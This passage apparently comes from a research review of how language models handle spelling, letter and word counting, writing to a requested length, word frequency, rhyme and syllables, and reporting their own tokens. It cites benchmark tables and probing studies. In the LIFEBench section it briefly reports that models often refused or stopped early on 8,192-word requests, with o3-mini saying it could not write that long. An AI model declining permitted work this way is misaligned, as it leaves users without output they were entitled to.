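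An experiment by Hiraoka and Inui gave further evidence that later letters depend on more than the embedding. They disabled the 100 units in Llama 3 that contributed most to a given letter position. This did little harm for the first two positions but considerably more from the third onwards.

Amber didn't fit the pattern. Its embeddings carried little information even about first letters, and its attention did not peak at the breakthrough. Amber also had the smallest vocabulary of the four, which should have made spelling easier to learn by Cosma and colleagues' account. But the models had different training data, so this is weak evidence against that account.

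The probe results may overstate how much the later layers add. A probe on the embedding can use only the token, while a probe on a later layer can also use the letters that the model has already written. After "o r a n g", for example, the last letter of "orange" is easy to guess.

A model can spell a word and still miscount its letters, partly because it spells one letter at a time. It runs through all its layers again for each letter and can use the letters it has already written. When it gives a direct answer about the number of r's in "strawberry", it has no written letters to work from. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that models learn spelling as a separate skill, which doesn't automatically carry over to tasks such as spelling backwards.

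### Counting in a single pass

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, could count by adding one in each layer, but it would eventually run out of layers. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) puts the limit at roughly one step per layer, so a network with N layers could count to about N or a fixed multiple of it.

If models need one layer for each item they count, a shortage of layers can't explain mistakes about the three r's in "strawberry", since even small models have more than three layers. Zhang and colleagues, who also argue from depth, accept that a model such as GPT-4 should have enough layers to count to ten. The explanation also doesn't fit Dai and Fan's results, in which Claude Opus 4.6 counted 618 separate items without reasoning, a task that would take hundreds of layers at one item per layer.

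A transformer can also count without going step by step, because attention processes all the tokens at once. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, worked out when this is possible. In their task, the network receives n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, and has to say how many of them match the last one:

y = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ 1[xᵢ = xₙ]

The bracket equals 1 when a token matches the final token in the sequence and 0 otherwise. For the sequence "a a b b a c c d a", y is 4.

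One layer is enough to count a token's occurrences if the embeddings have at least as many dimensions as there are different tokens. Each token then gets its own dimension, and attention averages over the sequence. If 4 of 9 tokens are "a", the average has 4/9 in the dimension for "a", and the network multiplies this by 9 to get 4. With fewer dimensions than tokens, the embeddings have to overlap, so other tokens distort the count of a's.

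Yehudai and colleagues describe a second method of counting that works even when the embeddings overlap. The last token attends only to copies of itself, so if there are four copies, each gets a quarter of the attention. The network then has to turn 1/4 back into 4. This is easy for small counts, because 1/2 and 1/3 are far apart, but 1/40 and 1/41 differ by only 0.0006. The part of the network that does the conversion has to grow in proportion to the length of the text to tell such values apart.

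These results show limits on counting in long texts with large vocabularies, but they don't rule out counting the letters in a word. English has 26 letters, and even the small model that Sato and Sasano trained had embeddings with 768 dimensions. A word never has enough distinct letters to reach the limit, so the theory doesn't predict that words with more distinct letters will be harder. Xu and Ma found that such words were no harder for GPT-4o or Llama 3, which is consistent with the theory, although they took it as evidence against Yehudai and colleagues.

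*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) gives further reason to doubt that the architecture is the obstacle. It proves that transformers can express conditions far more complicated than simple counts, such as whether the number of a's times the number of b's exceeds the number of c's.

A network that could count in principle won't necessarily learn to do so in training. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) found that transformers with one or two layers struggled to extend counting beyond their training examples. Those with four layers succeeded, but different kinds of counting required different ways of encoding each token's position.

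Training also matters for ready-made models. Yehudai and colleagues asked four small models for direct answers about lists of 5 to 30 numbers. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 got much worse as the lists grew. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training had emphasized code, mathematics or logic more, did far better, though their errors also increased with length. Each setting was tested on only ten lists, so the exact error rates are uncertain.

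### Which cause explains which mistakes

Mistakes in counting letters come mainly from the counting itself. GPT-4o-mini's direct answers were mostly wrong on long strings even when each letter had its own token, and Dai and Fan's models lost count of items scattered among others. Uzan and Pinter found that errors in counting letters in words increase with the true count but hardly at all with the number of tokens. The formal limits on counting are too high to explain a mistake about three r's, so it's more likely that training doesn't produce a reliable way to pick out and tally letters in one pass. Tokens that hide individual letters add to the errors, especially in unusual strings, as the gains on Zhang and colleagues' short strings show.

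Mistakes about position are mainly due to the tokenizer, which leaves out the spelling of each token, and to training text that rarely supplies it. To place the "b" in "strawberry", a model needs to know that "str" and "aw" have five letters in total. To place the "y", it also needs the length of "berry". Embeddings encode a token's first letter much better than its later ones, and they encode less about the spelling of long tokens than of short ones. This would explain why GPT-4o makes more position errors when the letter is in a longer token, but the probing studies used other models, so the match is only suggestive.

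## How well do models judge the length of a text and the frequency of a word?

Measuring the length of a text and finding how often a word occurs in it both require counting. Models are unreliable at both, even though tokenization doesn't obscure words the way it obscures letters. They are much better at judging how common a word is in English, probably because common words appeared more often in their training text, so they don't have to count anything to answer.

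### Comparing the lengths of two words

Researchers seem not to have directly tested questions such as "Is 'strawberry' longer than 'house'?" However, Xu and Ma asked for the length of single words, and GPT-4o was right 92% of the time. If it compares two words by working out both lengths, and its errors are independent, it should get at least 0.92², or about 85%, of comparisons right. The real figure should be higher because a small error rarely changes which word is longer. A model that miscounts "strawberry" as nine letters will still rank it above "house". Most mistakes should occur with words whose lengths differ by only a letter or two.

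The smaller open models in that study were much less accurate. Whether they can still tell a long word from a short one depends on the size of their errors.

### Counting the words in a sentence

The closest test of word counting uses lists rather than sentences. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models lists of 3 to 15 items in brackets and asked them to reply with only the number of items. Some lists contained common English words, and others contained random strings of letters and digits.

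| Model | Common words | Random strings | Usual mistake with common words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 93% | Too high |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 92% | An even number for an odd one |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58% | 77% | An even number for an odd one |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45% | 70% | An even number for an odd one |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43% | 54% | Too low |
| Gemma-2-27B | 38% | 46% | An even number for an odd one |
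| OLMo-2-32B | 30% | 45% | Too low, often 8, 9 or 11 |

Qwen2.5-32B correctly judged the length of every ten-word list but only 5% of eleven-word lists, for which it strongly favoured the answer 12. This bias toward even numbers seems to begin before chat training, since Qwen models without it already did better on even lengths. Chat training widened the gap.

The tokenizer doesn't explain these mistakes. Random strings took about four times as many tokens per item as common words, yet every model counted them more accurately. Ait Hou and colleagues point out that the strings are easier to tell apart, which may have helped. A probe could usually recover the true count even when the model's answer was wrong.

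Sentences may be harder than lists because they don't mark off each word as an item. Word-counting rules can also give odd results. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tests instructions to write an exact number of words and splits text at spaces, so a heading marker standing on its own counts as a word.

A yes/no question about length doesn't need an exact count, however. A model that counts twelve words in an eleven-word text can still correctly answer "Is it longer than ten words?", though it would get "Is it longer than eleven words?" wrong. If models answer such questions by counting, small errors matter only for texts close to the threshold. A model that is poor at exact counts could therefore be fairly accurate overall on a set of length questions with well-spaced thresholds.

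### Estimating the length of a long passage

There is even less evidence about long passages. The closest experiment, *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), asked models to write texts of 128 to 8,192 words and state the actual word count at the end. It therefore tested models on text they had just written rather than text someone gave them.

Most models gave counts closer to the requested length than to the actual length. GLM-4-9B-Chat gave the requested number even when its text was much longer or shorter, so it was evidently repeating the instruction. OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more accurate, although Gemini's counts were consistently too low.

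In a second experiment, models had to insert a marker after every 100 words. o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning kept close to that interval, while Qwen2.5-7B's markers were anywhere from 50 to 800 words apart.

Neither experiment gives an error rate for judging a supplied passage. With such a passage, the model has no requested length to copy, which removes one source of error but also a useful clue. A model answering directly probably can't give an exact count, since the best model in Dai and Fan's tests lost count after 627 identical items. It may still be able to give a rough estimate, which for most texts is enough to answer a question such as "Is it longer than 1,000 words?"

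### Writing to a requested length

*LIFEBench* mainly tests whether models can write to a given length. It covers 26 models and requests for 16 to 8,192 words. The table shows how far some of them were from the requested length on average when writing in English:

| Model | 128 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 8,192 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0% | +5% | +4% | −80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +3% | −13% | −36% | −48% |
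| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1% | +50% | +17% | −17% |
| GPT-4o | −2% | −7% | −75% | −88% |

These averages slightly understate the models' errors, because texts that are too long cancel out texts that are too short. The average error regardless of direction, across all lengths in English and Chinese, was 13% for o3-mini and 28% to 31% for the other three models.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also scored each text from 0 to 100, with a heavier penalty for being too short. A text 20% below the requested length scores 37, and one 20% above it scores 67. Only o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 60 or more.

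A model may do badly here for reasons other than misjudging length. When asked for 8,192 words, models often refused or stopped early, and o3-mini sometimes replied that it couldn't produce a text that long. A model may also do well by drafting a text and counting its words before answering, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did when it reasoned. Still, the models that stated their word counts more accurately tended to write closer to the requested length, so the two abilities are probably related.

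Newer models can still do poorly on short requests. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, GPT-5.5's scores ranged from 43.0 to 67.0 across six wordings of the instruction.

### How often a word occurs in a text

Dai and Fan found that models are weak at counting scattered items, so they should also be weak at counting how often a word such as "house" occurs in a text. But Dai and Fan used artificial sequences, and direct tests on ordinary prose are hard to find.

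Such a test would have to account for models that habitually answer "1", because most words in a short text, apart from common ones such as "the" and "of", occur only once. As with letters, detecting whether a word occurs should be easier for models than counting its occurrences.

### How common a word is in English

Models judge word frequency well. *Corpora and AI / LLMs*, a page on English-Corpora.org, compares the judgments of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini with word counts from the Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA), a collection of one billion words. In each of two tests, the models had to rank five sets of five adjectives by frequency. For example, "similar" ranks 751st in COCA, "silent" 2,424th, "sticky" 6,983rd, "strenuous" 15,428th and "scanty" 31,312th.

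GPT-4o put the words in all ten sets in the right order. Gemini swapped two neighbouring words in three of the sets, so it ordered 97 of the 100 pairs of words correctly. The second test used sets of words typical of one kind of writing, such as fiction or academic prose, and was hardly more difficult.

The gaps between the words were large, with most words at least twice as far down the list as the one before. In a harder test, the models had to sort 25 adjectives into five levels, ranked near 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000. GPT-4o was off by 0.72 levels on average and Gemini by 1.04, compared with 1.6 for random guessing. GPT-4o's worst miss was "constituent", which it placed near 10,000 when the adjective is near 40,000. It may have ranked the noun instead, which is more common.

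The models were much worse at coming up with rare words themselves. Asked for adjectives ranked near 50,000th in frequency, GPT-4o gave "volatile" (7,828th) and "bland" (10,941st). Across all frequency levels, its suggestions were off by an average of about 18,800 places. This matters less for a question-based embedding, where the model only has to judge words already in the text.

These tests are small, and they cover only two models. Much larger studies exist, but they ask about familiarity instead of frequency.

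### Familiarity ratings

Psychologists want to know how common words are because people recognise common words faster. Brysbaert, Martinez and Reviriego Vasallo (2024), in *Moving beyond word frequency based on tally counting*, asked a language model to rate how familiar words are. The instructions in these studies define a familiar word as one that people see or hear often and recognise easily, and the ratings run from 1 to 7.

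The model's ratings correlated strongly with people's ratings and with how often words occur in large text collections. *AI-generated estimates of familiarity, concreteness, valence and arousal* (Martínez, Conde and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study in Spanish with GPT-4o, and *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) repeated it in German with GPT-4o-mini.

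| Language | Correlation with people's ratings | Correlation with word counts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.67 (subtitles) |
| Spanish | 0.72 | 0.74 (subtitles), 0.68 (written texts) |
| German | 0.85 | 0.72 (subtitles, blogs, tweets and newspapers) |

The ratings also predict how people read. In a lexical decision task, people see a string of letters and decide as quickly as they can whether it is a word. In the largest Spanish dataset, the model's ratings correlated at 0.76 with how many people recognised a word, compared with 0.60 for the best word counts. The correlations with response time were closer, at −0.76 for the ratings and −0.72 for the counts, and are negative because people respond faster to familiar words. The counts were slightly better than the ratings at predicting how long people take to start reading a word aloud. In German, Conde and colleagues also looked at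 how long readers' eyes rested on 1,810 compound nouns, and the ratings and counts both correlated with this time at −0.34.

The model may have memorised published ratings. Schepens (2026), in *Assessing the Validity of LLM-Derived Psycholinguistic Measures*, proposes to test this with models whose training data is public. The German results already suggest that memorisation isn't the main explanation. The correlation of 0.85 is based on new ratings that Conde and colleagues collected for about 11,000 words, and GPT-4o-mini can't have learned those ratings in training.

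The model does make some large errors. It gave "Hakenkreuz" (swastika) a familiarity of 1.02, while people gave it 6.35. Most of the words it underrated this badly were taboo, perhaps because its developers had trained it to avoid them. That doesn't explain "Ecktisch" (corner table), which got 1.06 from the model and 5.75 from people.

Familiarity is also not quite the same as frequency. "Fußballfanatiker" (football fanatic) is rare, but any German speaker understands it at once. In one older German study, people rated how often they came across words, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with word counts but only at 0.55 with the model's familiarity ratings. The familiarity studies are therefore strong evidence that models have learned a good deal about word frequency, but they don't show how accurately a model would answer a direct question about it.

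### Why a word has no single frequency

A question about a word's frequency has to specify both the corpus and what to count. Conde and colleagues give the example of "Haus", German for "house". In a corpus of 25.4 million words from subtitles, "Haus" itself occurs 10,265 times, and "Hause", a form used in the phrases for "at home" and "homewards", occurs 11,174 times. With the other forms they list, such as the plural "Häuser", the total is 22,658, more than twice the count for "Haus" alone. One could also include compounds such as "Krankenhaus" (hospital), which occurs 2,929 times.

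The choice of corpus matters just as much. In the Spanish study, word counts from subtitles and written texts correlated at only 0.70. GPT-4o's ratings agreed with the subtitle counts slightly better than the written-text counts did, so it is hard to say which corpus was the right standard for judging the model. A corpus can also make a rare word look common. The German verb "darren", which means to dry wood in an oven, is rare but seems common in subtitles because so many characters in English-language films are called Darren.

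Even when the question names a corpus, a model may misjudge which words are common in it. *Corpora and AI / LLMs* reports that GPT-4o, when asked to list the 150 most common words on web pages, left out "I", which ranks 13th in a 14-billion-word web corpus, and included "click" and "website", which aren't in that corpus's top 150. The model's list for English in general was much closer to the real counts.

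Yes/no questions about word frequency are probably safest when they compare words that are far apart in frequency. "House" is more common than "scanty" in almost any corpus. The answer to a question such as "Does the text contain a word that occurs less than once per million words?" depends much more on the corpus, and the model has to estimate a number that it can't look up.

### Word frequency in a model's probabilities

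A model's output can reflect word frequency even when nobody asks about it. Language models work by assigning a probability to each possible next token, and these probabilities tend to be lower for rare words. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, measured this with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

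surprisal(wᵢ) = −log p(wᵢ | w₁, ..., wᵢ₋₁)

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is. Momen and Zarrieß calculated it for 15,155 words in their sentences, using eight sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. Rarer words tended to have higher surprisal, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.61. The correlations were weaker for larger models, probably because they use context better.

After only 128 training steps, the smallest Pythia model's surprisal for a word correlated at 0.95 with how rare that word had been in the training text so far. The model seems to have learned little at that point except which words are common. As training continued, the correlation fell to about 0.60.

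Those sentences came from existing texts, where rare words may also appear in unusual contexts. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) controlled the words more closely by generating sentences from fixed grammatical templates. The same kind of sentence could be "Victoria finds this book" or, with rarer words, "The jockeys antagonize this reformist." In all seven of the tested models that had no chat training, the average log probability per word fell steadily as the words became rarer. It dropped by 2.58 from the most common words to the rarest, which is a factor of about 13 in probability if the logarithms are natural.

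The models' accuracy on grammar was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower for very rare words than for common ones. In most pairs such as "this reformist" and "these reformist", they still preferred the grammatical phrase. The lower probabilities therefore reflect the words' rarity much more than any confusion about the sentence.

Someone with access to a model's probabilities could use them to estimate how rare the words in a text are, instead of asking the model. The estimate would be rough, because the probabilities also depend on context. For example, "fro" is a rare word, but it is almost certain to follow "to and".

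## How well do models judge rhyme, syllables and sound?

Training text directly shows how common a word is but gives only indirect evidence of how it sounds. A text-only model gets no audio, so it has to learn pronunciation from spelling patterns, phonetic transcriptions in dictionaries, and rhymes in poetry. Models encode a good deal of information about how words sound, but they often fail to use it when they answer a question.

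### Why rhyme is harder than spelling

In the strict sense, two words rhyme when they sound the same from the last stressed vowel onwards. The ending "ough" sounds different in "cough", "though" and "through", which rhyme with "off", "go" and "blue" respectively. A model could therefore spell all six words correctly and still misjudge which of them rhyme.

Some of the missing information is in the embeddings. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) trained a probe to identify the speech sounds in a word from its embedding in the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The probe was right for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% for random embeddings. It didn't have to recover the order of the sounds, which also matters for rhyme.

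McLaughlin and colleagues then altered a word's embedding by weakening the pattern for its vowel and adding the pattern for another vowel. As they made this change larger, the model tended to switch to rhymes with the new vowel. So even this small model uses information about sound when it produces rhymes.

### Finding rhymes and counting syllables

*PhonologyBench* (Suvarna, Khandelwal and Peng, 2024) tested six models on three tasks in English: writing a word's pronunciation in phonetic symbols, counting the syllables in a sentence, and giving five words that rhyme with a given word. The models are now old, but later studies reuse the tasks and the human scores.

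| | Rhymes for common words | Rhymes for rare words | Syllable counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.1% | 46.1% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.5% | 42.7% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 62.4% | 39.6% | 55.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 38.4% | 17.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.4% | 15.6% | 6.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.1% | 8.3% | 6.8% |
| People | 86.4% | 60.4% | 90.0% |

The human scores for rhyme come from two native speakers and are not an upper limit on performance. Suvarna and colleagues counted a suggested rhyme as correct only if it was in an online rhyming dictionary, and they acknowledge that the dictionary's lists may be incomplete.

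To count syllables, a model must know how words sound and keep a tally. A program that counted the vowel letters in each sentence was right 12.1% of the time, more often than any of the three open models. One published answer from Llama 2 shows both kinds of error. For the sentence "She meets him randomly in the woods at his family's cabin", the model gave "meets" and "woods" two syllables each and "cabin" only one. Its counts for the individual words happened to add up to the correct total of 16, but it reported 11, which is the number of words.

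Tokenization may also make pronunciation harder for models. GPT-4 correctly transcribed 58.0% of frequent words that were single tokens and 49.2% of those that the tokenizer split. Claude 3 Sonnet had a larger gap, 64.8% against 47.3%, even though the words were sorted with OpenAI's tokenizer rather than its own. So the split words were probably harder for other reasons too, such as their length.

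### Prompts that teach phonology

A model may have the relevant knowledge and still score low. Jang, Ahn and Shin (*P-CoT*, 2025) gave twelve models the PhonologyBench tasks with prompts that imitate a lesson. Each prompt sets up a teacher and a student, defines the relevant term, and works through one, three or five examples in small steps. For syllables, the student identifies the vowel sounds in each word before counting. Another condition gave the models examples from the same set without the lesson.

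The table gives the best score in each condition. The rhyme scores are for common words.

| Model | Rhymes: plain prompt | Rhymes: examples | Rhymes: lesson | Syllables: plain prompt | Syllables: examples | Syllables: lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 26.8% | 28.5% | 78.8% | 2.9% | 4.4% | 26.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.6% | 57.6% | 73.0% | 7.3% | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 74.7% | 86.0% | 20.8% | 20.9% | 22.2% |
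| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.5% | 70.5% | 82.4% | 21.1% | 26.9% | 57.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4% | 77.3% | 83.2% | 20.2% | 32.9% | 32.6% |

Mistral-7B gained 52 percentage points on rhymes, and GPT-4o came within half a point of the human score. On rare words, Gemma 2 9B rose from 40.5% to 62.3%, slightly above the human 60.4%. Five worked examples can't supply the sounds of 300 other words, so the models must already have stored information about many of these rhymes. The examples alone showed the answer format but barely helped, so the lesson did more than show the format.

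Syllable counting improved much less evenly. GPT-4o stayed near 20% whatever the prompt, which suggests that knowing the sounds wasn't its main difficulty.

### Recognising rhymes in a poem

PhonologyBench tests whether models can produce rhymes, but a question-based embedding would need them to judge whether a text rhymes. Plecháč, Šeļa and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to judging in *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition*. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 a hundred poems in each of seven languages and asked the models to identify all the rhymes at the ends of lines.

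Two experts marked the rhymes in each poem. The F1 score combines the share of a model's rhymes that an expert also marked with the share of the expert's rhymes that the model found, and a perfect score is 1. In English, the two experts scored 0.88 against each other, while the models scored between 0.57 and 0.67. RhymeTagger, a much simpler program that learns which sounds tend to recur at line ends, scored 0.86. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the agreement between experts, and it did so only on French poems and against only one of the two experts.

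Many of the mistakes reflected spelling rather than sound. The models failed to recognize that "praise" rhymes with "days", and they grouped "she", "blue", "glide" and "alone" as rhymes, though these words share little except a final "e". They also missed the rhyme between "drawn" and "on", which exists only in some accents.

Plecháč and colleagues conclude that the models lack any representation of sound, but this is hard to reconcile with the probe that recovered speech sounds from Llama's embeddings. It seems more likely that models have some information about sound but don't reliably compare the sounds of two words when asked.

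The task also required models to work out which lines to compare. In one poem whose even lines rhymed, a model paired each line with the next and listed "head" and "stallion" as a rhyme, which looks like a mistake about the poem's layout. A question about just two words would avoid such mistakes, so these scores may understate how well models can judge whether two words rhyme.

### Greek rhymes and a rule-based sound checker

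Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026), in *LLMs Got Rhythm?*, asked for finer judgments in Modern Greek. Greek classifies rhymes by the position of the stress, and a rhyme can have further features as well:

| Rhyme type or feature | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | Stress on the last syllable | kardiá / fotiá |
| Feminine-2 | Stress on the second-to-last syllable | anavióni / aplóni |
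| Feminine-3 | Stress on the third-to-last syllable | stómata / sómata |
| Rich | The consonant before the stressed vowel also matches | kalá / malá |
| Identical pre-rhyme vowel | The vowel before the stressed syllable also matches | xanthí / grafí |
| Mosaic | The rhyme spans more than one word | ónomá tis / o bátis |
| Imperfect | The sounds match only in part | gánete / gínete |

In the headline results for identifying rhymes, Claude 3.7 scored about 40% and Claude 4.5 scored 54% with written-out reasoning. But Claude 4.5 also scored 54% with a prompt that didn't request reasoning steps, and 46% with one that did. The percentages correspond to 26 test items, so the gap between 46% and 54% is two items. Reasoning helped GPT-4o far more, raising its score from 8% to 50%.

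These scores appear to cover only the stress type, because models rarely got the full set of features right and never did so for mosaic rhymes. Random guessing among the three stress types would score about 33%, higher than several models scored. Some of the errors may come from the program that extracted answers from the models' replies, because many of the recorded answers are fragments such as "OF", "IN" and "STRESS".

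Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina also built a rule-based program that checks sound. It divides words into syllables, finds the stress from the accent marks in Greek spelling, converts the letters to sounds and compares the endings. They report 100% accuracy for it, but its own output served as the answer key, so that figure doesn't show how often the rules are right.

The checker was more informative when models wrote poems on request. Each of 26 requests specified a type of rhyme. If the checker found an error, it sent the model a description of it, and the model could try up to 15 times.

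| Model | Valid poems without the checker | Valid poems with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 3.8% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 42.3% |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.0% | 34.6% |

GPT-4o once wrote a feminine-2 rhyme when the request was for feminine-3, and it switched to words with the right stress after the checker pointed out the error. The checker rejected rhymes of the wrong type, so the low scores without the checker don't mean that the models couldn't rhyme at all. For example, it rejected a rhyme from Claude 3.7 because the consonants before the stressed vowel matched, which the request had ruled out.

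Repeated attempts would also have helped without any feedback. If a model succeeds 3.8% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has about a 44% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. The feedback may therefore account for much less of Claude 3.7's improvement than it appears to in the table.

### Knowing a sound and using it

Yue, Shen and Lu (2026), in *Phun-Bench*, separated knowledge of pronunciation from the ability to use it. They chose Chinese because its characters don't spell out their sounds as an alphabet does. They first asked models to write characters in pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese sounds in Latin letters. Then they set tasks that depend on the sounds:

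| Task | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasons first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a frequent character in pinyin | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Write a less frequent character in pinyin | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Recover an idiom from characters that sound the same | 61.8% | 66.4% | 97.7% |
| Write a line that rhymes on the last syllable | 82.7% | 81.6% | 97.0% |
| Write a line that rhymes on the last two syllables | 7.2% | 8.3% | 84.8% |

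In the pinyin test, people scored 98% on frequent characters but only 72% on less frequent ones, so the models gave the correct pronunciation more often than people did. In the idiom task, people were almost always right. The human scores come from three students who answered small samples.

The idiom task shows most clearly where the models fail. Models were given four Chinese characters that made no sense together but sounded exactly like a well-known idiom, and had to name the idiom. GPT-4o could convert such strings to pinyin 99.6% of the time and name an idiom from its pinyin 94.6% of the time. Doing one step after the other should have given the right idiom about 94% of the time, but GPT-4o was right only 61.8% of the time when it answered directly. It could do both steps but often didn't combine them in a direct answer.

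Yue and colleagues propose that models connect words that sound alike through their pronunciations and have few direct links between the words themselves. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning supports this, since it converted the characters to pinyin before looking for the idiom. The pattern was less consistent for single characters, perhaps because models can memorise dictionary lists of characters that sound the same.

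Pinyin can mislead a model just as English spelling can. DeepSeek-R1 treated "qù" and "gǔ" as a rhyme because both end in the letter u, although the vowels sound different. Other failures on double rhymes came from misidentifying the last or second-to-last character of a line rather than misjudging its sound.

One task in *Phun-Bench* comes close to asking models for a direct judgment of sound. Models had to choose which of four words sounds most like a given word. For "tānwèi" (stall), the answer was "dānwèi" (unit), and the other options, such as "yīnwèi" (because), shared only the second syllable. On such questions, the largest Qwen3 model scored 45% with reasoning and 27% without it, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. When the right answer differed from the given word only in tone, the same model scored 99% with reasoning and 63% without it.

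### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Models write rhyming verse more fluently than their scores for recognising rhyme suggest. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) checked the line endings of poems by open models against a pronouncing dictionary. Each model rhymed between 3,794 and 6,929 different words, even when only rhymes at most two lines apart were counted. These counts measure the range of the models' rhymes, not how often an intended rhyme failed.

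This is partly because a model can prepare a rhyme in advance. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". Internal patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began writing the second line.

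To test whether these patterns affected what the model wrote, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the one for "rabbit", and the model ended its line with "habit" instead. They also inserted the pattern for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time, even when this broke the rhyme, such as "green" following a line that ended in "light". They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

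Later work disagrees about how common this is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that adjusting internal activity can change the rhyme that a wide range of models produce. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from internal activity at the line break in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, and more easily in larger ones. But when they swapped internal activity between texts, they found that only Gemma 3 27B depended on the information at the line break. A model may therefore hold information about a coming rhyme there without using it.

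Producing a rhyme is also easier than judging one because the model can choose the word. The answer lists in PhonologyBench contained about 1,200 acceptable rhymes per word on average, and a model needs only one familiar rhyme to finish a couplet. A model that judges rhyme has to handle whatever words are in the text, including pairs such as "praise" and "days" whose spellings hide the match. Much of the advantage in writing disappears when fewer words qualify, as happened with double rhymes in Chinese and the specified rhyme types in Greek.

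## Can a model report its own tokens, and other surface facts that it holds internally?

A model has to infer how a word sounds from indirect evidence, but it receives the tokens themselves. GPT-4, for example, receives "strawberry" as three tokens. That doesn't mean it can report the number, because a model can use a fact about its input without being able to state it. Tokenization and the length of a line of text are both examples.

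### Why receiving the tokens isn't enough

A model learns to state facts that help it predict text, and its training text rarely mentions how its tokenizer splits a given string. Most people who wrote that text didn't know which tokenizer would process it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how models describe their own behaviour, points out more generally that training doesn't select for accurate self-knowledge.

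Models also seem to put split words back together. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) took words that are normally single tokens, such as "cats", and split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". It then checked which word the model's internal representation of the last piece most resembled. For 93.2% of the split words, this was the original word in at least one layer. Reassembling words helps a model understand a sentence, but it doesn't train the model to report where the tokenizer split them.

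In 2024, Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves and includes tasks on counting and predicting their own tokens. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Laine and colleagues found several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, somewhat good at predicting their own outputs. Predicting outputs is a different skill from describing a tokenizer, since a model can predict its next word without knowing how many tokens the word has.

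*Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers, such as the second character. This didn't clearly improve their performance on the Situational Awareness Dataset, so training on one kind of self-prediction doesn't seem to carry over to others.

Some newer studies concern tokens that a model has yet to process. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) asked coding agents to estimate how many tokens a task would take. Without a worked example, GPT-5.2's estimates were usually too low, and their correlation with the actual counts was only 0.18 for input tokens and 0.21 for output tokens. However, this mostly tests whether a model can predict how much work a task involves.

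*How Much is Left?* (2026) instead trained a probe to estimate the number of tokens remaining in an answer from a model's internal numbers. In one maths answer, the probe's estimate jumped from 71 to 277 when the model wrote "Wait", although the true number was about 800. The model's internal numbers may have reflected that more work remained, or the probe may have learned that "Wait" tends to come before a long continuation.

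### The right answer depends on the model

A model that answers a question about tokenization may describe the wrong tokenizer. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that Claude splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while Gemini and Grok split it into five. GPT-4's tokenizer produces six. The differences can be even larger for long numbers. Token counts in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) suggest that two recent Claude models group digits in threes, so a 40-digit number takes 14 tokens. Qwen2.5 uses one token per digit, so the same number takes 40.

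The text about tokenizers in a model's training data is likely to describe older ones. For example, websites explain that "strawberry" is three tokens, which is correct for GPT-4 but not for GPT-4o when there is a space before the word. If GPT-4o reported three tokens for "strawberry" in the middle of a sentence, it would probably be repeating a fact about GPT-4. OpenAI has also enlarged its vocabulary, from 100,277 tokens in GPT-4 to 200,019 in GPT-5, according to *LLM literacy series*.

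A model can also answer correctly from memory, so a fair test would need strings whose tokenization nobody has published. It would also need to specify the tokenizer. The prompt in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) includes the phrase "how many tokens are used in the text" but doesn't specify a tokenizer, so a model could give a count that is right for another model's tokenizer.

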